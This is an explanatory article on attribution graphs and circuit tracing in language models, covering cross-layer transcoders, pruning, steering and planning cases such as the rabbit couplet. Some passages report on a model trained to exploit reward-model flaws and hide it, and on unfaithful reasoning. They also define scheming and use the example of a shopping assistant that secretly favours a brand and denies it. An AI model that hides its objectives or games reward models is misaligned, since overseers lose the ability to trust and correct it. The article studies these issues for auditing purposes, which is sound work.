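# Attribution graphs and circuit tracing as evidence of goals inside language models

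## What are attribution graphs asked to show about a model's goals?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model produced one token (a word or piece of a word) of output. The AI company Anthropic introduced the graphs in their present form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to many kinds of mechanism, including arithmetic, translation and medical diagnosis, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Some findings looked like planning, and others like a concealed motive. These findings are relevant to an old worry in AI safety that a model might pursue goals its developers did not choose.

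### How a transformer picks the next token

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determines which earlier positions the token takes information from. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within each position separately. It passes the vector through a bank of simple units called neurons and adds the result back into the stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Better matches get higher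 scores, which are converted to probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a language model is given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and continues with "Austin". Either it represented Texas as an intermediate step, or it had memorised a shortcut. Reading the program can't show which happened, because training produced the steps and nobody wrote them. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

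Researchers can rarely find a single neuron that represents Texas, because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to describe the same activity with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit is called a feature, and it is a direction in the model's internal activity that switches on for a recognisable kind of content. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which roughly a hundred are active at any one token position.

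People label each feature with a short description, such as "Texas", after looking at the passages on which it is most active and the tokens whose scores it raises. No feature comes already labeled "goal". When Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in the open Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the features involved appeared to be ordinary word features, which represent a word such as "accountant" whether or not the model is planning. Whether such a feature amounts to a plan depends on when it is active and what it causes, which a graph can show.

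### Why look inside at all

Asking a model for its reasons is easy, but its explanation may not describe the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word, got 95, and then asked how it had reached that answer. The model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. In the attribution graph for the same answer, one path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out that it must end in 5, and the two combine. This mismatch doesn't imply deceit, because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do sums separately.

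Longer written reasoning has the same weakness. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a standard demonstration in which researchers add a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model's answers shift even when its written reasoning never mentions the hint. Anthropic researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 for this in 2025. According to the summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the reasoning was faithful to what drove the answer as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint. Developers can also train a model, intentionally or not, not to reveal what drove its answer.

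Watching what a model does only partly reveals its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal, and that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when good behaviour happens to serve it. Their agent, a language model moving through a grid towards a target square, picked up a key in 17% of runs on a grid with no door to open. The runs alone don't show whether the key was one of the agent's goals or whether the agent picked it up out of habit, because keys in mazes are usually useful.

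Three of the 2025 case studies are directly relevant to goals. While completing a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before it began the line ending in "rabbit". When a user guessed the answer to a cosine problem that the model could not compute, the model worked backwards from the guess to an intermediate figure that would fit. Researchers also deliberately trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models (networks trained to imitate human ratings) and to conceal that it was doing so. A feature for those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations with that model.

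Lindsey and colleagues describe many of these cases in the same terms. They write that models "use these goal representations internally to select for goal-maximizing behavior" in both the rhyme and cosine examples. But the "goal" in the couplet is a word at the end of a seven-word line, while in the model trained on reward-model flaws it is something like a standing policy, so good evidence for one can be no evidence for the other.

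### Five claims

It helps to pull apart five claims, each of which asks more than the one before:

1. An observer can read a future output from the activations. For example, the model's internal state at the end of a story prompt allows a good guess at which animal the next sentence will introduce.
2. A representation of the future output causes that output (forward planning). Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and features for "Austin" are already active. Switching them off stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later.
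3. The same representation also shapes the steps on the way (backward planning). Features for "accountant" cause a model to write "an" and not "a", so that the noun will fit.
4. One internal state steers many different behaviours towards one end across many contexts (a lasting objective). Imagine a shopping assistant in which features for a certain brand tilt its product comparisons, its repair advice and its summaries of customer reviews.
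5. The model does not disclose that objective when asked (a hidden objective). A customer asks the assistant whether it favours any brand, and it answers that it does not.

### Reading a future output and causing it

Much of the earlier work on planning in language models relies only on showing that information can be read from a model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those activations. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the peak of probing to 2016–2019 and credit it with a rich catalogue of the information in activations. Under the definition in *ParaScopes* (2025), a model plans at a given scale if content at that scale is decodable before the model generates it. By that standard, even the small model Llama 3.2 3B does limited planning. Usefully, anyone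 can test this definition without first settling what planning is.

Hanna and Ameisen think it is far too permissive to count a model as planning whenever a probe can predict later tokens from its activations. Suppose a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has reached 4, a probe could probably predict the 12 that comes four steps later. But the model only has to add two to the last number, so nothing inside it needs to refer to 12 until 12 is the next output. The probe succeeds because the activations encode the current number, which determines all the later ones. Ordinary text is less regular, but the same thing happens in a weaker form. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that decodable information about the future may simply be information that is useful for the current prediction.

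They also tested this by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B and close to 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models. They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found what determines the choice, the new animal should have appeared. This happened in under 10% of cases for every model they tried, and in most cases the animal did not change. A plan stored at earlier positions in the prompt could have survived the swap, so the experiment does not prove that there was no plan, but it is strong evidence against treating what the probe read as the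 plan.

A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the probe down into features and switched off groups of them. Switching off features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Switching off an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and switching off random features flipped 1%. The probe's weights therefore gave some indication of causes, but only about one in eight of the features it weighted most was also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

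The reverse can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping some middle-layer activations in vision models that count objects changed the models' answers, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. Activations can therefore affect an answer even when a probe fails, and swapping them does not by itself show what information they contained.

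Attribution graphs are attractive for studying goals because they give each unit both a label for its content and an estimate of its effects. But these are effects in a substitute for the model, so researchers still have to steer the original model by setting features to chosen values and observing what changes.

### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen define *latent planning*, planning that a model does without writing the plan out, by two conditions. Take an input that is n tokens long. The model must have a representation of some token or concept t that

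- causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning), and
- causes the model to output a context that licenses t (backward planning).

Because k must be greater than 1, at least one token separates the input from the target, and the backward condition concerns how the model produces the tokens in between. "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows how a case can fail this condition. Features for "Austin" may well be active at the word "Texas", and the model may depend on them to write "Austin". But a model could predict the intervening word, "is", without knowing what the capital of Texas is. Unless the Austin features help to produce "is", the model has a target but does not prepare for it.

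The article before a noun is a better case, because only the noun determines which article is right. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct next token is "an", because the noun is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that when the models had correctly written "an", setting the features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely. When the models had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely. Neither change did much when "a" was the right answer, which makes sense if "a" is the default and a plan matters only when it has to override the default.

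The model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word in two pieces, in which case there is nothing to plan. Sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" address this objection. Here the model has to write "is" because the number that follows is 1. Features for the number had a similar effect on the verb, and a model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as one word.

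Backward planning is the harder condition to check, because some words need a more specific context than others. In the animal stories, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox". Many animals are small and curious, so even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, the words before it would show little sign of that. The evidence is clearest when the planned word restricts what can come before it, as when a word starting with a vowel sound needs "an" or a rhyme needs setting up.

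### From a plan to an objective

A plan that covers only an article and its noun is very short. To say that a system has a lasting objective, we would need evidence that the objective persists beyond the sentence and appears in other conversations about other topics.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a formal answer. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure compares two predictors of the system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues the candidate goal with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The other guesses uniformly. The score is the average log-probability that the goal-based predictor gives to the actual choices, at whatever level of competence fits best, minus the same quantity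 for the uniform guess. Take a mouse that can go left or right and turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score, in natural logarithms, is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge two problems with applying the measure to language models. If the only outcomes considered are the words the model outputs, any deterministic model is perfectly goal-directed, because some contrived goal always makes exactly those words the best ones. The score also covers only the situations tested, so a spurious goal that coincides with the real one in those situations scores just as well. They propose that knowledge of the algorithm inside the network could help with both problems. This suggests that internal evidence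 would need to show a state that represents some outcome beyond the next few words and keeps steering the model towards that outcome when circumstances change.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the part about changing circumstances more precise. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. One could test the shopping assistant by telling it that its praise now drives customers away from the brand. The praise should stop if the brand features belong to an objective of selling the brand, and will continue if they belong to a habit of praising it. Most trained systems with fixed weights don't meet this definition, because they would adapt only if someone retrained them, but a language model might adapt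 to a change described in its prompt.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can identify a specific goal. They argue that for every goal, such as winning a tennis match, there is a slightly more detailed one that fits the same behaviour, such as winning it by a margin, and that looking at internal states does not remove the difficulty. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure. An auditor does not need to be that sceptical, since a coarse answer is enough for someone who wants to know whether the assistant will still favour the brand next month. But the objection does apply to the labels researchers give to features. A feature named after the brand is compatible with an objective to sell the brand, to sell the most expensive product, or to please whoever wrote the training data. Researchers can distinguish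 these objectives only by testing cases where each would lead to different behaviour.

### Concealment and scheming

To call an objective hidden, researchers need evidence that the model has the objective and that it fails to disclose it. It may fail to do so because it has no access to the mechanism, as with its account of how it added 36 and 59, or because training discouraged any mention of the objective. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model trained to exploit flaws in reward models was penalized during training whenever it referred to those flaws, and that this is why it kept its motives secret when asked.

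Scheming requires more than either. Hanna and Ameisen briefly describe it as models working towards secret goals, but it is fully worrying only if the secrecy serves the goal, meaning that the model hides its goal because disclosing it would get in the way. For the shopping assistant, the brand features must then be among the causes of the denial, and the assistant should admit its preference if doing so would sell more. A model that had merely learned never to discuss its preferences would deny them whether or not admitting them would sell more.

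## How is an attribution graph built?

To find out whether the brand features cause the shopping assistant's denial, researchers need to know which internal steps led to it, and an attribution graph should list them. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a more readable substitute for part of the model. They correct the substitute until it matches the model on one prompt, then measure how much each piece of it contributes to later pieces. Finally, they discard most of the resulting graph and group what remains by hand. Training the substitute takes by far the most computing time, but they only have to do it once for each model.

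In the earlier example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph starts from Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, "Austin", and extends back through the features that were active to the words of the prompt.

### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs are the hardest part of a transformer to trace. A concept such as Texas typically involves many neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly, so the effect of one concept on the next depends on everything else in the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this problem with an idea that two earlier groups had proposed but not explored in detail. They trained an auxiliary network, called a transcoder, to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input. The transcoder's units serve as the features.

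Sparse autoencoders, the more common tool at the time, find features at a single point in the model. A transcoder's features also approximate the computation between two points, the MLP's input and its output, so researchers can calculate how one feature affects another without analyzing the neurons in between. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features no harder to interpret. In a blind rating of randomly chosen features, they could interpret 41 of 50 from a transcoder and 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

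They also tried to work out what some features in the small model GPT-2 respond to by looking only at their connections, not at any text. One feature received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons inside academic citations, then checked the passages on which it was most active and found that it does. So a feature's connections can help show what it does, at least for a pattern this regular.

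### The cross-layer transcoder

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, so a feature that reads from the residual stream at layer 5 writes only to the output of layer 5. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. For a single token position, let xₖ be the residual stream at layer k. The activations of the features at that layer are

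aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

Here Eₖ is the encoder, a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying a feature's row by xₖ gives a number that measures how strongly the stream points in that feature's direction. JumpReLU leaves the number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise, so most features are inactive on any given token.

The CLT then estimates the output of the MLP at layer k from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

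ŷₖ = D₁ₖ a₁ + D₂ₖ a₂ + … + Dₖₖ aₖ

Each D is a decoder matrix. D₂ₖ, for example, has one column for each feature of layer 2. Each feature adds its column, multiplied by its activation, to the output of layer k.

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise the sum of two losses, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The first is the reconstruction loss:

L(reconstruction) = Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖²

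The vector yₖ is the real MLP's output, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The loss is therefore the squared distance between the imitation and the original, summed over layers. The second loss rewards sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once:

L(sparsity) = λ Σₖ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₖᵢ‖ · aₖᵢ)

The sums run over every feature i in every layer k. aₖᵢ is the feature's activation, and dₖᵢ is all of its decoder vectors joined end to end. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one, and the total penalty is close to a count of the active features. The constant c sets how soon the levelling off begins, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The formula includes the length of the decoder vectors because otherwise halving every activation and doubling every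 decoder vector would lower the penalty without changing the CLT's output.

The two losses conflict. A CLT with a very high λ would have short, readable lists of active features but would imitate the model badly. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Ameisen and colleagues trained on about 16 billion tokens, averaged 235 active features per token.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths in the graph. Models often carry information forward by repeating it layer after layer. One proposed reason is that the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so older information fades unless later layers amplify it. With per-layer transcoders, each repetition becomes a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. In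 graphs of an analogy between capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. The shorter paths are much easier to read, but they may skip steps that the model takes.

### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with the output of every MLP replaced by the CLT's estimate. It keeps the original attention layers and runs on any text, but errors at early layers carry over to later ones and add up. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

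If a substitute model answers "Houston" where the original model answers "Austin", its steps can't explain the original's answer. So Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. At every layer and token position, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate, yₖ − ŷₖ, and add it back as a constant. With these error terms, every layer's output and the final scores are identical to the original model's. The error terms are only valid for that prompt, so a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas would need new ones.

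They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a factor that depends on how large the stream has become.

The purpose of all this is to make the effects between features linear. An effect is linear if doubling the cause doubles the effect, and if two causes acting together have the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary transformer, three things prevent this:

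- The attention pattern depends on the content of the stream, so adding a feature can change which positions a later token takes information from.
- The divisor in normalisation depends on the whole stream, so adding one feature shrinks the contribution of all the others.
- The neurons in an MLP respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

In the local replacement model, the attention patterns and normalization denominators are constants, and features replace the MLP layers. Between one feature's output and another's input, a vector undergoes only additions and multiplications by fixed quantities. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature.

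The local replacement model can match the original model exactly on one prompt and still take different steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a curve at one point and departs from it further away. Because the attention patterns are treated as constants, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it came from those positions.

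### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- Input nodes represent the tokens of the prompt.
- Feature nodes represent active features, each at a particular token position. A Texas feature that is active on two words gives two nodes.
- Error nodes represent the error terms. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the CLT accounts for them.
- Output nodes represent the likeliest next tokens, such as "Austin".

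An edge from a source s to a target t measures how much the source directly adds to the target's input:

Aₛₜ = aₛ wₛₜ

The source's activation is aₛ, and the connection's weight is wₛₜ. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that in the simplest case, with per-layer transcoders and both features at the same token position, the weight of the path along the residual stream is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. This weight depends only on the trained transcoders, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt.

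Information can also travel through attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A head takes the vector at an earlier position, transforms it with a fixed matrix that determines what kind of information it copies, and multiplies it by the attention weight. A path may pass through several heads in a row, or pass some layers without entering a head at all. The weight wₛₜ adds up all of these paths:

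wₛₜ = Σⱼ dₛⱼᵀ Jⱼₜ eₜ

The sum runs over the layers j that the source writes to before the target reads. The vector dₛⱼ is what the source writes to layer j per unit of activation, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix Jⱼₜ is the combined effect of all paths from layer j at the source's position to the target.

Suppose the source is a feature at the word "Dallas" and the target is a feature at the final word, "is". The numbers are made up. Each position has its own residual stream, so every path between the two features runs through attention. One head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5, and the vector it copies has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector. A second head has an attention weight of 0.1 and a dot product of 1.0. The connection weight is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.4. If the source's activation is 2.0, the edge is 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8.

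The target's total input, which researchers call its pre-activation, is the sum of its incoming edges:

hₜ = Σₛ Aₛₜ

Suppose an input token contributes another 0.1 and an error node contributes 0.3. The target's total input is then 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the quarter that comes from the error node is unexplained. If the target's threshold is 1.0, the target is active. Without the Dallas feature, its input would be 0.4 and it would be inactive, so the Dallas feature is necessary for this step in the local replacement model.

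The sum gives the input to the feature before the threshold applies. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image-generating diffusion models, decomposes this quantity because the split into contributions is exact and is informative even for an inactive feature. An auditor could use this to investigate what kept a feature inactive, for instance a feature for admitting a preference when the shopping assistant gave its denial. By default, though, the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues contain only active features, so the auditor would need to suspect that feature in advance and add it.

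The software works backwards from a target, using the same procedure that computes gradients during training. A single backward pass yields all of the target's incoming edges, so the software doesn't have to list the paths one by one. For an output node, it replaces the encoder vector with the token's vector from the model's vocabulary, minus the average over all tokens. The edge then measures how much a feature raises the score of "Austin" compared with an average token.

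Hanna and Ameisen computed edges for at most 7,500 features per graph. They used the most likely tokens as output nodes, adding tokens until they covered 95% of the probability or reached ten. Building a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model, so graphs are quick to make once the transcoders exist.

### Influence and pruning

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, most of which hardly matter. To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's indirect influence on the output, which covers every route through the graph. The direct edge from a node to the output is a poor measure of the node's importance, because a feature for Texas may affect the output mostly by activating other features that raise the score of "Austin".

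They first replace each edge with its absolute value and divide it by the total coming into the same target. Each number is now a share of the target's input. In the example above, the shares are 0.67 for the Dallas feature, 0.08 for the input token and 0.25 for the error node. Let A now stand for the matrix of all these shares. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix A² contains the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Total influence is

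B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so there is a longest possible path and the series comes to an end. The right-hand side gives the same answer in one calculation.

If the target feature in the example supplies 60% of the input to the output node for "Austin", the Dallas feature's influence through this path is 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.4, and the error node's is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. When a graph has several output nodes, a node's score is its average influence on them, weighted by the probability of each token.

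Influence scores use absolute values, so a feature that strongly suppresses "Austin" scores as high as one that strongly promotes it. The scores help identify which features matter, but a reader has to check the signs of the original edges to see whether a feature promotes or suppresses an output.

The software prunes the graph in two steps. It first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues say they picked these thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

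The pruning threshold greatly affects how complicated the model looks. When the model had to complete an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes in the graph of that computation, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Pruning removes weak but persistent influences, so a pruned graph could miss a hidden objective that acts through them.

### Labels and supernodes

After pruning, researchers have to work out what the features represent. Features in early layers usually respond to particular words, and features in late layers usually promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. For example, a late feature that promotes the word "Austin" is labeled "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers label them partly by looking at the features connected to them.

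It is easy to mislabel a feature. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues judged from the surrounding text that one feature represented sums ending in 5. It actually responded to the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They could find the mistake by checking all 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100. Researchers can't check every possible input for a feature labeled "wants to please the user".

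A single feature is also often narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger CLTs had more specific features. Researchers therefore merge nodes that play the same role into a supernode. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. All three mattered only because the word starts with D, so the researchers grouped them together.

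To find the edge between two supernodes, researchers add up the input each member of the target supernode receives from the source supernode, then take a weighted average of these sums. Members that get most of their input from outside their own supernode get more weight.

Researchers have no fixed rule for forming the groups. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes merged features active in similar contexts and sometimes features with similar effects or similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to make about the mechanism. They tried automatic clustering and found that no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Until such a method proves reliable, the simple diagrams in published case studies depend partly on the researchers' choices, and any word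 like "goal" or "plan" is one the researchers introduce when they form the groups.

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues formed supernodes including "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In their diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which activates "say Austin". "Capital" activates "say a capital", which also activates "say Austin". A shortcut also links Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. The model therefore appears to reason in two steps and use a memorised association at the same time.

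### Steering the original model

Everything up to this point describes the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers steer it.

To change a feature in a per-layer transcoder, researchers run the model up to the relevant layer, compute the feature's activation, and choose a new value. They multiply the change in activation by the feature's decoder vector and add the result to the MLP's output. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2.0, they can switch it off by subtracting 2.0 times its decoder vector, or set it to -2.0 by subtracting 4.0 times the vector.

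A CLT feature writes to many layers, so researchers risk counting its effect twice when they remove it. For example, a feature might read at layer 1 and write to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2's output may have caused part of layer 3's output. Removing the feature's contribution at layer 2 would then also shrink layer 3's output, so removing its contribution at layer 3 as well would take away too much.

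Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally on the prompt and record the MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose a range of layers, for example 1 to 5.
3. For each layer in the range, take the recorded MLP output and adjust it for the change in the feature.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these adjusted values, and let the model compute all later layers as usual.

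The change can have knock-on effects only after layer 5, because the outputs inside the range can't respond to it. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns from the normal run. An alternative, which they call iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range so that knock-on effects can occur there too. This captures more of the consequences, but errors accumulate as the features are repeatedly computed and decoded.

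Researchers must choose both the range and the strength of the change. For each supernode in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues picked the range that suppressed the output most. Switching features off was often not enough to change the output, so they set the features to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, and that the rest keeps working unless they overcompensate. Both choices make the effects look larger than plain removal would, which affects how much a successful test proves.

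On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues finished labeling and grouping the features before measuring any effects of steering. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features became less active, the "say a capital" features stayed about the same, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital," the model's completions were not capitals.

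To swap one state for another, the researchers then made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had a group of "California" features in the position where the "Texas" features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

I think a swap is better evidence than suppression, because suppressing features can spoil an answer in many ways, while the correct capital of a different state is hard to get by accident. The rest of the computation must have taken the new state as its input and looked up the capital as before. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

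### Open tools

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't make these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can make them for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, which participants in the company's fellowship programme developed with Decode Research. Researchers can use it to compute graphs, display them and steer the model. The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a browser and has, for example, a public graph of the Dallas prompt for Google's Gemma-2 2B, made with per-layer transcoders.

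PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, on the main public index of Python software, lists ready-made transcoders for five families of models:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | cross-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer |

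The smallest of these need little hardware, and the library's tutorial runs on free cloud processors. By August 2025, users had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to a joint review by researchers from five organisations (opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath). The review reports that several groups had re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings, though mostly on small models with less interesting behaviour. In 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs that also cover attention, using tools from the group OpenMOSS.

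Training a new CLT is the most computationally demanding step. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take over 3,800 hours. The interpretability company Goodfire trained its own CLT for GPT-2 Small, with about 590,000 features. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" contained features that promote larger numbers, as earlier work on that model would predict. The researchers examined the most influential features one at a time instead of grouping features into supernodes.

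Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, a library that handles the whole process from training to display and uses circuit-tracer for the graphs. They used it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B. For the Llama model, they trained a CLT with about a million features in 17 hours on eight H100s, after compressing the model's recorded activity from about 20 terabytes to about 4. To their knowledge, CLT-Forge was the first open implementation to train a CLT for a language model of that size. Many open models are far larger, and for most of them, a researcher who wants to look for goals with a CLT must first find the computing power to train one.

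## Do language models plan ahead when they write rhymes?

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the last word must both rhyme with the end of the first line and make sense after the words before it. A model could improvise, writing the second line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. When Lindsey and colleagues studied couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku, their graphs pointed to planning, although they had expected improvisation.

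### The rabbit couplet

The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, choosing the most likely token at each step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found an important group of features active on the line break, before the second line began. If the model had improvised, the important features would have been active near the end of the second line, some promoting words that rhyme and others promoting words that fit the story. In the graph, features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which then activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed into features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit".

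To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token position after another, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break.

The researchers also made a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features on the line break appeared in this graph too, and promoted features that are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote a line that suited the other candidate, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

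To test whether this worked beyond one couplet, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" or "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", depending on the injected word.

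When they injected nothing, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may have failed to capture the features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. Researchers can't tell which is true from the graph, because the planned-word features would be missing in either case. The 70% figure doesn't help either, since it measures how often the model uses a planned word that researchers inject, which could be much more often than it plans a word on its own.

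### Does the injection just make "rabbit" likelier?

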